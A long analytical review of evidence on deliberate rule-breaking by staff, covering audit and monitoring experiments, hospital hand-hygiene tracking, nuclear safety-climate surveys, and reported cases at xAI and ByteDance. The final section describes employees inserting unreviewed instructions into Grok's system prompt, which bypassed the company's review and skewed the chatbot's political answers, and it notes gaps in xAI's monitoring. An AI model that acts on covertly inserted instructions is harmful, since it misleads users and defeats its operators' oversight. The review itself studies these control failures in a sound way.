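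This is probably the best experimental evidence on staff who knowingly falsify records. Cheating went up when the visible checks went down, which gives no support to the fear that monitoring makes matters worse overall. The experiment also suggests that a company can waste a good detection system by keeping quiet about the results. NRC inspectors told Entergy something similar about its integrity audits in 2021.

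*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another call-centre experiment, in which more than 80 workers made over 6,500 calls to donors under different pay contracts. When pay depended on how a worker did relative to colleagues, productivity was higher than under a fixed wage, but workers also cheated considerably and sabotaged one another.

So an employer can cause deliberate violations by the way it designs a job. The schedule pressure on TEPCO's maintenance staff was broadly similar. The experiment doesn't show whether removing such pressure would also stop cheating that has become a habit.

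### Tracking badges in hospitals

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands when they enter a patient's room, but on average they do so less than half the time. A nurse may have to do it up to 100 times in a 12-hour shift. Some lapses are deliberate violations and others are due to forgetting, and researchers can't distinguish the two by counting dispenser uses.

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studied 71 hospital units that gave caregivers radio badges. A badge recorded when its wearer used a hand sanitiser dispenser, so managers could see what each person did. According to a conference summary by Staats and colleagues, the units, at 42 hospitals, switched the system on at different times over three years. This let the researchers separate the effect of the badges from a general trend or a public campaign.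 The design is weaker than random assignment, because the hospitals that bought the system first may have differed from the others, but much better than a simple before-and-after comparison.

According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, hospital staff used hand-hygiene dispensers 28.4 times per bed per day in the 17 days before tracking began and 46 times at launch, an increase of 62%. Use by workers without tracking badges didn't change. Among tracked staff, use kept rising until month 20, then declined. After three years it was back to the level of the first month, still far above the level before tracking. The researchers calculated that the decline would take ten years to erase the whole gain.

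Units where staff already washed their hands more often gained more from the badges than units with poor habits. This does not fit easily with the theory of motivation crowding, in which conscientious staff have the most goodwill to lose. Staff in units with strong norms may have seen the badges as support for something they already believed in, or the managers who had built those norms may also have made better use of the data.

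### What happened when the tracking stopped

Nine of the units later stopped tracking individuals but left the dispenser counters running. Hand washing there fell below its level before the badges arrived. UCLA Anderson Review reports a fall from 35 uses a day before the study to 28.4 afterwards, but it also gives 28.4 as the average before tracking began, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The abstracts by Staats and colleagues confirm the decline but don't give its size.

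The researchers suggest that three years of external pressure had crowded out the staff's own motivation, so little remained when the pressure ended. This is the most direct field evidence for crowding out in a workplace, but the nine units were not chosen at random. A hospital might drop a monitoring system because its managers have lost interest in hand washing, and staff would probably wash less under such managers anyway. Staff might also take the removal as a sign that hand washing no longer mattered, without feeling any differently about their own duties.

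Whichever of these explanations is right, a manager who starts monitoring individuals should expect problems when the monitoring stops. Peach Bottom handled this sensibly in the late 1980s by replacing the round-the-clock monitors with random checks. Entergy's integrity audits look more vulnerable to this problem, since the company set them up voluntarily and could presumably drop them.

*Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an Israeli intensive care unit that gave its staff personal bracelets linked to transmitters on the dispensers and in patient areas. The system failed and the unit removed it.

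Running the monitoring in bursts might slow the decline. *How much does an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system affect compliance*, from Becker's ASC, reports that one group of researchers switched a system on for four weeks every six months. Staff participation fell during each spell and rose again at the start of the next. That rise suggests that novelty matters, which is a reason to vary an audit from time to time. But staff can also tell when they aren't being monitored if the system runs for only four weeks in every 26.

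### Compliance with and without an observer

Most of the nuclear plants relied on people to watch other people, and hospital research on this approach is discouraging. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes research conducted over four years at an intensive care unit in São Paulo, Brazil. In one phase, a person watched staff while an infrared device counted the same kind of events. The observer recorded 64.7% compliance and the device 70.6%. When the device ran around the clock with no observer present, it recorded 40.3%, from more than 26,000 hand hygiene opportunities.

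Staff cleaned their hands much more often when an observer was present, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Part of the gap could have another cause, such as busier or quieter hours, since the device also ran at night. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) compared human auditors with electronic monitoring and found that the auditors' effect on hand hygiene lasted only a limited time.

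The gap makes observation a poor way to measure conduct. A hospital that relied on the observer in São Paulo would have believed that staff broke the rule about 35% of the time, when the true figure was nearer 60%. Waterford's twice-monthly observations of the fire watch had the same weakness.

### Random safety inspections in California

Inspections by a government agency resemble audits, except that the agency punishes the employer rather than the person who broke the rule. Comparing inspected firms with others does not reliably show whether inspections work, because inspectors usually go where accidents have already happened.

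In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied firms in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety regulator had picked at random for inspection. They compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible for a random inspection but hadn't received one. Injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected firms, and the cost of injury claims was 26% lower. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

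The cost of injuries fell more than their number, which suggests that inspected firms really did become safer. Firms could also have lowered the injury count by discouraging workers from claiming, but serious injuries cost the most and are the hardest to hide.

The study doesn't measure rule-breaking by staff. A firm could cut injuries by putting a guard on a machine, even if its workers behaved as before. In that case, the regulator's inspection, a detection control, would have led the firm to introduce a prevention control. This might be a good model for an internal audit if managers respond to a false log entry by examining the route and the staffing as well as the person who signed.

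### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a few dollars, for parents who came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the centres with the fine roughly doubled over the following weeks. When those centres dropped the fine, late arrivals stayed at the higher level.

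Economists often cite this as a case of crowding out. Before the fine, parents who came late felt bad about imposing on a teacher. Afterwards, they were paying for extra time. In terms of the deterrence model, the fine added a small expected penalty but removed the guilt, which had been a stronger deterrent.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation, in which nobody's feelings change. Parents may not have known at first what the centre would do if they were often late, and they might have worried that it would ask their child to leave. In this explanation, they inferred from the small fine that the centre would do nothing worse, and they still believed this after the centre cancelled the fine.

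If the fine crowded out guilt, an employer should be wary of any penalty that looks like a price. If it instead revealed that the centre was lenient, only a weak penalty does harm, and a large one could still work. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because it tested only one small fine, at six centres. The parents were also customers, so they couldn't lose a job or a licence for being late. The study is a good reason to avoid token fines for rule-breaking, but it gives little reason to think that dismissal or a suspended licence would have the same effect.

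### Audits and people who speak up

Crowding out can also affect bystanders. Olken's experiment in Indonesia included measures to help ordinary villagers hold their officials to account. Officials had to explain their spending at three public meetings, which normally drew 30 to 50 people, mostly from the local elite. In some villages, chosen by a separate lottery, the researchers sent 300 or 500 written invitations before each meeting. In others, they also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations, and someone read a summary of the replies aloud at the meeting.

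The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but on average neither version had a clear effect on missing money. The invitations did reduce missing wages. A villager who doesn't get paid notices at once, whereas no single person loses much from a thin layer of gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did it, the forms went disproportionately to supporters of the village leadership. Companies face a similar risk if their confidential reporting channel is run by the managers whom people might complain about.

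Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's data in *Monitoring Corruption*, a working paper with the same main title as Olken's paper. They separated villages with audits from those without, and combined the invitations and comment forms into one community measure. The table gives the average share of spending that was missing.

| | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
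| No community measure | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Community measure through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

In villages without an audit, the community measure worked nearly as well as an audit alone, and Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that it was almost three times as cost-effective. Adding it to an audit brought no further benefit.

One possible reason is that both measures stop the same easy thefts, so adding the second prevents no more. But in villages without an audit, people at the meetings were also 27% more likely to raise problems related to corruption, and the meetings were more than twice as likely to result in serious action, such as replacing a supplier. Gonzalez and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that villagers who expected auditors saw less point in making an effort themselves.

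The finding is tentative because it comes from splitting up an experiment after the results were known, and the groups in the table are fairly small. If it holds up, it matters to workplaces like Peach Bottom and TEPCO, where insiders revealed the violations. A worker who knows that auditors check every log may feel that reporting a colleague is now somebody else's job. Nobody appears to have tested this in a plant, but a company could watch for it by tracking whether reports from staff fall after it introduces audits.

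### Changing what supervisors talk about

Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tried to change workers' conduct through their supervisors. Workers whose supervisor asked only whether the job would be finished on time would reasonably conclude that speed came first, even if posters promoted safety. In industrial plants, the researchers repeatedly asked workers what their supervisor had recently talked to them about, then gave supervisors regular feedback on how often safety came up. The supervisors' own managers could also see the results.

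Supervisors talked about safety more often, workers behaved more safely, and the plants' scores on safety climate surveys improved. The improvement continued after the feedback ended, perhaps because supervisors had come to see safe behaviour as part of their responsibility.

The conduct in question was ordinary unsafe behaviour on the shop floor. Some of it, such as leaving off uncomfortable protective equipment, was probably deliberate, but most of it was visible to anyone who walked past. A false log entry is not visible in this way, so a supervisor who talks about safety every day may never learn that a logged 3 a.m. round didn't happen.

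The method is directly relevant to River Bend, where the inquiry blamed supervisors and Entergy relied largely on training and meetings. Zohar and Luria repeatedly asked workers what their supervisors had said. Their way of preventing violations by workers depends on detecting lapses by supervisors, which may be why it did better than a course.

### Checklists in Michigan's intensive care units

Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein near the heart. If bacteria get in, they can cause a dangerous blood infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported on 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, that tried to prevent these infections.

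The programme asked doctors to follow five steps:

- wash their hands,
- cover the patient and themselves with sterile drapes and clothing,
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant,
- avoid putting the catheter in the groin where possible, and
- take out catheters that the patient no longer needed.

The doctors already knew the steps, but the programme made them easier to follow and harder to skip. Hospitals put all the supplies on one cart so that staff didn't have to search for them. A checklist set out the steps, and a nurse who saw a doctor skip one could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. The units also received regular figures on their own infections.

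The mean infection rate fell 82%, from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4, after 16 to 18 months. Members of the same team later found that the rate was still low about three years after the programme began.

The study had no comparison group, and infection rates were falling elsewhere too. In a similar English programme, Matching Michigan, hospital units joined at different times. Infections fell considerably, but the researchers concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend, since hospitals across the country were already working to reduce infections. In a randomised trial in American hospitals (Marsteller and colleagues, 2012), infections fell further in the units that started the programme first than in those still waiting. So the programme probably prevented some infections, but fewer than the 82% figure suggests.

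Newspapers tended to credit the checklist for the programme's results, but *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011), which Pronovost helped to write, gave more weight to social causes. Participating hospitals felt pressure to keep up with one another, staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, and the published figures acted as a form of discipline.

The cart and the nurse's authority are the parts most relevant to repeated violations. A doctor who leaves out the drape because it is three rooms away commits a situational violation, and the cart removes the reason for it. A doctor who finds the drape a nuisance has to skip it in front of a nurse who is allowed to stop him. Applied to a fire watch, this might mean fewer rooms on the route and two people signing for each round. The two could still agree to lie, so the second person has to be free to refuse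 to sign.

### Fatigue and reminders

A separate study by Dai, Staats and others gives some support for changing shift work. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it covered more than 4,000 caregivers at 35 hospitals. Staff washed their hands on entering a room 43% of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% of the time by the end. They knew the rule equally well at both times, so tiredness or the accumulated load of work probably caused the drop.

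The researchers did not test shorter shifts, and the last hours of a shift may be harder for other reasons. Still, the result fits the experience of Peach Bottom's overworked operators and guards. Checks at the end of a shift will tend to find more violations than checks at the start, and a manager who sees this pattern in audit results has some reason to examine working hours before looking for culprits.

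Reminders cost less than new shifts. *Comparison of two electronic hand hygiene systems using real-time feedback* covers six months in 2020 in a four-bed intensive care unit. Staff followed hand hygiene rules 59.1% of the time with a basic system that used radio badges, and 69.5% of the time with an improved version that had sensors on devices such as the patient's catheter and alerted staff when they needed to act. Such alerts are useful to staff who forget, but not to a worker who knows the round is due and has already decided to go home early.

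### Size, durability and side effects

The table sets the main studies side by side. The percentages describe quite different things, so a larger one doesn't mean a better measure.

| Study | What changed | Main result | What happened later | Deliberate violations by staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olken | Audit made certain | About 30% less missing money | Not studied | Yes, by village project officials |
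| Nagin and colleagues | Fewer visible checks | More false pledges by some staff | Not studied | Yes |
| Staats and colleagues | Individual tracking | 62% more dispenser use at launch | Slow decline, then below the starting level once tracking ended | Partly |
| Levine and colleagues | Random inspection | 9.4% fewer injuries | Not a measure of staff conduct | No |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | Small fine | About twice as much lateness | Lateness stayed high without the fine | No, by parents |
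| Zohar and Luria | Feedback to supervisors | Safer behaviour | Improvement continued | Partly |
| Pronovost and colleagues | Checklist, supplies and authority to stop | 82% fewer infections, with no comparison group | Rate still low after about three years | Partly |

Monitoring has the stronger evidence for an immediate effect. In Indonesia, a lottery assigned the audits and engineers independently measured the result, and the call-centre experiment used a count of false pledges that was hidden from staff. The evidence for the large fall in infections in Michigan comes from a much weaker study design.

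The gains from prevention seem to last longer, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Gains persisted after Zohar and Luria's feedback ended and for years in Michigan, whereas hand washing fell below its original level when hospitals withdrew the badges. Michigan, however, kept its carts and infection figures in place, so the follow-up shows that a programme can keep working while it continues. The badges also mostly kept working while in use, since hand washing was still well above its starting level after three years. A supply cart is easier to keep than a tracking system because nobody resents it and it costs little once it is in place.

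Most of the known side effects come from monitoring and sanctions. Officials shifted to hiring relatives, villagers left monitoring to the auditors, and parents treated the fine as a fee. The prevention studies report fewer side effects, but the researchers also had less reason to look for them. A nurse who can halt a procedure might delay urgent care, and supervisors who know that researchers will ask about safety talk could mention safety in every conversation without meaning it.

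Both prevention programmes also included monitoring. Researchers checked what supervisors said while the supervisors were changing how they talked, and Michigan's hospitals tracked their infection rates closely. The experiments closest to the case of staff who knowingly falsify records varied audits, visible checks and pay. None redesigned the task to make honest work easier, so Reason's preferred remedy has not been tested directly on staff who sign for rounds they did not make.

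## Surveys of safety culture and rule-breaking

After repeated violations, managers often conclude that their safety culture needs to improve, as River Bend's did in 2011. This remedy is hard to test by experiment because researchers can't randomly assign cultures to workplaces, so most of the evidence comes from surveys. Researchers ask staff how seriously their workplace takes safety, then check whether workplaces with better ratings have fewer accidents or less rule-breaking. Psychologists usually call what these surveys measure the safety climate, meaning how staff perceive the safety policies and practices around them.

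### Survey scores at 63 nuclear sites

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) reports a survey of staff at 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States, in the summer of 2010. Two of the three authors worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, and 2,876 gave usable answers.

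Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept 60 statements on nine themes, including management commitment, training quality and a questioning attitude, and averaged the answers to give each site a score. The mean was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

They then compared the scores with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next. The table gives the correlations for the overall score. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no consistent relationship. Here a negative figure means sites with better scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a result the researchers counted as statistically significant.

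| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings linked to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings linked to poor handling of known problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses the site hadn't dealt with adequately | −0.23 | −0.26* |
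| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Lost power production | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, more than chance would explain, since chance alone would produce about one. But only shutdowns, the handling of known problems, and chemical impurities were significantly correlated with the survey in both years. For the overall score, the same-year correlations were no stronger on average (about −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011), although Morrow and colleagues write that same-year links tended to be stronger.

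The overall score had no significant link with staff accidents in either year, although accident rates are a standard measure of safety in other industries. Some links with single themes didn't last. For example, sites where staff thought well of their training had fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010 (correlation −0.46), but the correlation was only −0.09 in 2011.

The most consistent result was for questioning attitude, meaning whether staff promptly notice and report problems. Sites that scored poorly on it had more allegations to the NRC in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). One explanation is that staff who don't trust the plant's own channels go to the regulator. Another is that unhappy staff complain both in surveys and to the NRC.

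None of the 11 measures counts deliberate violations. An inspection finding may involve a worker who ignored a procedure or one who never understood it. A plant whose staff falsify records skilfully could look good on some of these measures, because unrecorded problems are less likely to lead to findings. The study therefore can't show whether people at high-scoring plants forge fewer logs.

### What a correlation of this size means

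Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For the 2010 shutdowns, 0.37 squared is about 0.14, so differences in survey scores account for about 14% of the variation in shutdowns between sites. The rest reflects other factors, including chance.

Suppose there are 100 sites, and both measures follow a bell curve. If the two measures were unrelated, 25 of the 50 sites with above-average scores would have fewer shutdowns than average. With a correlation of −0.37, about 31 would. A regulator who inspected only the 50 low-scoring sites would miss about 19 of the 50 with the most shutdowns. It is therefore reasonable to use survey scores to decide which sites to inspect first, but not to skip the rest.

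Morrow and colleagues got higher figures by using all nine themes at once, which accounted for 52% of the variation in allegations in 2010 and 48% in 2011. These figures overstate the survey's link with allegations, because nine unrelated scores would account for about 15% of the variation among 63 sites by chance. Their adjusted figures, which allow for this, are 43% and 39%.

### Compliance and injuries in other industries

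Researchers have asked the same question in factories and hospitals and on oil platforms. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 studies to get a more precise estimate. The table gives its main results. "Individuals" compares each person's view of the climate with that person's own record, and "groups" compares the averages of whole teams or workplaces.

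| Link with safety climate | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with safety rules | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The researchers raised these figures to allow for imprecise questionnaires. Before the correction, the link with compliance among individuals was 0.36.

Compliance here means any safety behaviour that the employer requires, so a worker who forgets his goggles counts the same as one who refuses to wear them. Climate had a stronger link with voluntary behaviour, such as helping colleagues work safely (0.59 among individuals), than with compliance. Christian and colleagues suggest that climate matters less for mandatory rules because workers have to follow those anyway. That assumption fits deliberate violations poorly, because the people who commit them know that a rule is mandatory and still break it.

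They also found that people under more work pressure reported less compliance (−0.20). The link was stronger between groups (−0.38), although that figure comes from only three samples.

### Did the climate come first?

A plant with a poor safety climate may have more injuries because people there take less care. But people who have just seen a colleague get hurt may think worse of the plant's safety. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, so most can't separate these two explanations.

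Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, sorted studies by whether researchers measured a group's safety climate before or after the injuries. The correlation was −0.24 when climate came first and −0.29 when injuries came first, so injuries predicted later climate at least as well as climate predicted later injuries. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace.

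Staff's belief that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries better than the safety climate as a whole. Where staff held this belief, fewer injuries followed (−0.30), and the range of likely values didn't include zero. The climate as a whole predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, which suggests that an old survey is a poor guide to injuries.

Even if a survey finds a poor safety culture before the rule-breaking occurs, this doesn't show that the culture caused it, because something else may have caused both. If a plant is short of staff, people may rate its safety poorly in June and skip rounds in September. A campaign to improve the culture would then do little unless the plant also hired more people. The 2011 nuclear figures have the same weakness, since sites that had trouble in 2010 may have continued to have it, and Morrow and colleagues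 didn't adjust for this.

### What people don't admit

In many of these studies, the same person rates the safety climate and reports their own behaviour. Morrow et al. (2009), in *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior*, for example, asked 421 railway maintenance workers about both in one questionnaire. Someone who tends to tick favourable answers will report a good climate and good conduct, and someone in a bad mood may rate both poorly. This produces a correlation even if the climate has no effect on behaviour, a problem known as shared-source bias.

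Christian and colleagues looked for this bias and found little sign of it. Self-reports supplied 92% of their outcome measures for individuals, but climate was more strongly linked to injuries in official and medical records than to self-reported injuries (−0.42 against −0.21 for groups). This is reassuring about injuries but much less so about rule-breaking, because only one of their samples of individuals had safety behaviour measured by anyone other than the worker. Injuries often appear in medical records, but workplace logs can miss rule-breaking because a worker who skips a fire watch round records it as done.

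Underreporting can also hide a real difference. Suppose 20% of staff at one plant falsify records and half of them admit it in a survey. At a second plant, 40% do so, but only a quarter of them admit it because they fear punishment. Both surveys will show 10%. If the first plant also has the better safety climate, the results will not show that the plant with the better climate has less falsification.

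Even injuries are underreported. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear being disciplined or losing a bonus.

Questions about a person's own sense of duty are particularly uninformative. At the nuclear sites, nearly everyone agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and a worker who signs for rounds he hasn't walked would probably agree too. The average score for this theme was 6.54 out of 7, and it had few significant links with performance.

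Researchers can avoid relying on admissions by spending time with staff. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, studied rule violations in road maintenance through ethnography, which means observing people at work and talking to them over an extended period. Observers can learn about habits that staff would not report on a form. But crews may behave better when watched, as hospital staff did when someone observed their hand hygiene. Observers can also study only a few workplaces.

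### The reasons staff give

British Rail's shunters are among the best-studied rule-breakers. In *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*, Free (1994) examined shunting for the company after investigators had identified violations as a serious problem. In *Not Working to Rule*, Lawton (1998) then asked shunters why people broke the rules. They commonly answered that the forbidden way was quicker, that the worker was inexperienced, or that there was too little time or too much work. Fewer said that a rule was impossible to follow, although the rule against standing between moving wagons sometimes was.

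Hudson and colleagues name four main reasons for violations: workers expect to have to bend the rules to finish the job, they feel skilled enough to manage without following every step, they see chances for a short cut, and the work is badly planned. Managers are responsible for fixing the poor planning and the expectation that rules must be bent. Even with better planning, workers would probably still feel able to skip steps and see chances for short cuts.

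Alper and Karsh (2009) reviewed studies of violations in several industries, including health care, mining, aviation and railways. The causes they collected included competing goals, faulty rules, poor training, and jobs or equipment that didn't suit the workers. Because the studies differed in their questions and methods, their review can show that time pressure and unworkable rules matter in many industries, but not what share of violations they cause.

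Survey respondents may also give the reason that sounds best, such as being too busy rather than wanting to go home. Accident investigations provide a partial check, because someone other than the person involved decides on the cause. Morgan, Abbott and colleagues (2016) describe a study of ten years of Australian rail incidents in which time pressure and heavy workloads were associated with slips and lapses, gaps in training with mistakes, and social norms with violations.

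This seems to contradict the shunters' answers, but both could be right if violations that began under time pressure have since become routine. Investigators would then find that breaking the rule was normal, while workers would remember the original excuse. Investigators may also look harder for a bad culture once they have decided that an act was deliberate.

### Can managers change the culture?

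Many safety specialists treat culture as a way to improve safety. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) argue that organisations can change their safety culture most effectively by working on how managers behave and make decisions. On this view, staff notice what managers ask about and reward, and act accordingly.

Miller and colleagues cite all three studies above as evidence that safety performance improves as culture improves. But these studies mostly compared workplaces with one another and didn't follow any of them as their culture improved. Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site once and say their results can't establish cause. A plant that raises its score from 5.2 to 5.8 after a campaign won't necessarily perform like one that has scored 5.8 for years, particularly if staff have merely learned which answers managers like.

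Repeated surveys provide better evidence than a single survey. EFCOG's *Interpretive Guide* (2023), from a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, describes one contractor that surveyed its staff in 2017 and again in 2020. Scores improved significantly in several categories, and the company compared them with its performance data. But this was only one company surveyed twice, so anything else that changed between 2017 and 2020 could explain a match between scores and performance. Zohar and Luria's supervisor trial supports the lever view more strongly, because the researchers changed what supervisors did and conduct improved.

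Critics reply that culture is mostly a result of how an organisation arranges work, power and incentives. The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that talk of safety culture tends to draw attention away from power and conflicts of interest. The term came into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when nuclear experts called for a safety culture to supplement formal procedures. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason describes the operators there as caught in a "system double bind". They were running a test related to keeping the emergency cooling pumps powered during a blackout, and Reason traces their violations partly to the conflict this created, which better attitudes in the control room wouldn't have removed.

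The surveys can't easily settle this dispute, because they mix the two sides' explanations. Christian and colleagues count work pressure, training and reward systems as parts of the safety climate. If overworked staff break more rules, that supports the critics, but it also appears in the data as a link between climate and compliance. He et al. (2019), in *How is safety climate formed*, more usefully treat the climate as an outcome and ask what produces it. A literature review for the NRC also called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen a safety culture.

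The lever view seems right that managers matter, but too hopeful about what they can achieve by talking. Staff judge a manager's commitment partly by whether she delays a restart or pays for another person on the night shift. Both sides would expect the culture to improve if she does these things. The critics' doubts are better founded when she only announces that safety comes first, and Entergy's record supports those doubts. Even real changes may work slowly. Morrow and colleagues quote the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who thought it much easier to build on a culture's strengths than to overcome its limits by changing it.

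A company with random audits could test the link between culture and deliberate violations directly by comparing each department's survey score with its share of false records. Entergy was unusually well placed to do this after 2018 because it had both organisational health surveys and integrity audits across its fleet. If departments with poor scores had more false records, managers could change staffing or supervision in some of them first and see whether the audits then found fewer false records there.

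## Reported rule-breaking by staff at AI companies

No regulator lists willful violations by staff at AI companies the way the NRC does for nuclear plants. Outsiders learn about them from company statements, journalists, lawsuits and the people involved, so even basic facts are often uncertain. The cases with the most public detail are unapproved changes to a chatbot at xAI, alleged sabotage by an intern at ByteDance, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers over their handling of sensitive information. The xAI case comes closest to a repeated violation.

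### Two unapproved changes at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on Musk's social network, X. Along with each question, Grok receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions from the company. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change what Grok tells its users without retraining the model.

In February 2025, X users noticed a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that an employee had added it without checking with anyone, according to Fortune (2025). He said the person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

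This may not have been a deliberate violation. The employee meant to change the prompt but may not have known that the change needed separate approval. Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the line would help, and that code reviewers missed it, eWeek reports. The Decoder (2025) adds that this happened before a larger update went live. If so, the employee may have put the line through the normal process and assumed that was enough.

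In the early hours of May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. IT-Online quotes the company's statement that the change broke its internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI also admitted someone had got around its existing review process for prompts.

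That is closer to a deliberate violation, because a person who goes around a review probably knows it exists. But xAI didn't name the person, so outsiders can't tell whether the same person made both changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what happened to the staff involved.

An unapproved instruction had now reached the live chatbot twice in under three months. Babuschkin's comments in February suggest that xAI attributed the problem to a new employee who hadn't yet learned how the company worked. xAI can't have fully blocked unreviewed changes at that point, because it promised to do so in May.

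### The July test of xAI's remedies

xAI promised three things in May, according to The Decoder. It would tighten its reviews so that no employee could change the prompt alone, which is a prevention control if software enforces it. It would also publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. Publication and monitoring are mainly detection controls. Publication had a good record already, since it was users reading the prompt who caught the February change.

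Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed a software update and didn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule, so by its account this wasn't a third violation. The incident still tested the remedies, because public scrutiny and monitoring should catch bad instructions whether or not somebody broke a rule to add them.

Publishing Grok's instructions worked in part. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had changed the public instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders could see that change and connect it with Grok's offensive posts, but xAI blamed different instructions. According to The Verge's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, the company said that a change on July 7 had unintentionally added an older set of instructions,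 which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people.

If the public file didn't contain the older set of instructions, anyone who checked it was reading different instructions from the ones Grok followed. The file would have had the same weakness as a paper fire watch log. It would be reliable only if somebody regularly compared it with the instructions the live system receives.

Monitoring seems to have done worse. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update was active for 16 hours. A team on duty day and night should have noticed much sooner that the chatbot was praising Hitler. Perhaps xAI hadn't set up the team yet, or the team saw the posts but lacked the authority to switch the bot off.

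The July failure provides almost no evidence about enforced review. Two people can approve a harmful update in good faith, and xAI didn't claim that anyone had avoided a review this time. A log of attempted changes, including every unapproved one the system refused, would be better evidence. xAI could also occasionally ask a trusted employee to submit an unapproved change to check that the system still rejects it.

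### An intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former intern, the doctoral student Tian Keyu, of sabotaging AI research. It alleges that he tampered with the code of a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance dismissed him in August.

ByteDance confirmed the intern's dismissal only in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). In the South China Morning Post, Chen describes rumours of significant damage to the company's large language model. ByteDance said the intern had interfered with one research project in its commercial technology team and hadn't affected official projects or other business. It also informed his university and industry associations, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern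 for Sabotaging AI Training*.

In November, ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but a claim of this size against an intern is unusual, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2024).

If the allegation is true, the violation was clearly deliberate, because nobody tampers with a training project for two months thinking the employer allows it. But the public evidence consists almost entirely of ByteDance's own account. The lawsuit was still pending in early December, when Yicai Global reported that a paper with Tian as its first author had won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. ByteDance's commercial technology department had published the paper jointly with Peking University. The award shows that he did valuable work at ByteDance,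 but it isn't evidence for or against the tampering. There seems to be no English-language report of a verdict, although Chinese media may have covered one.

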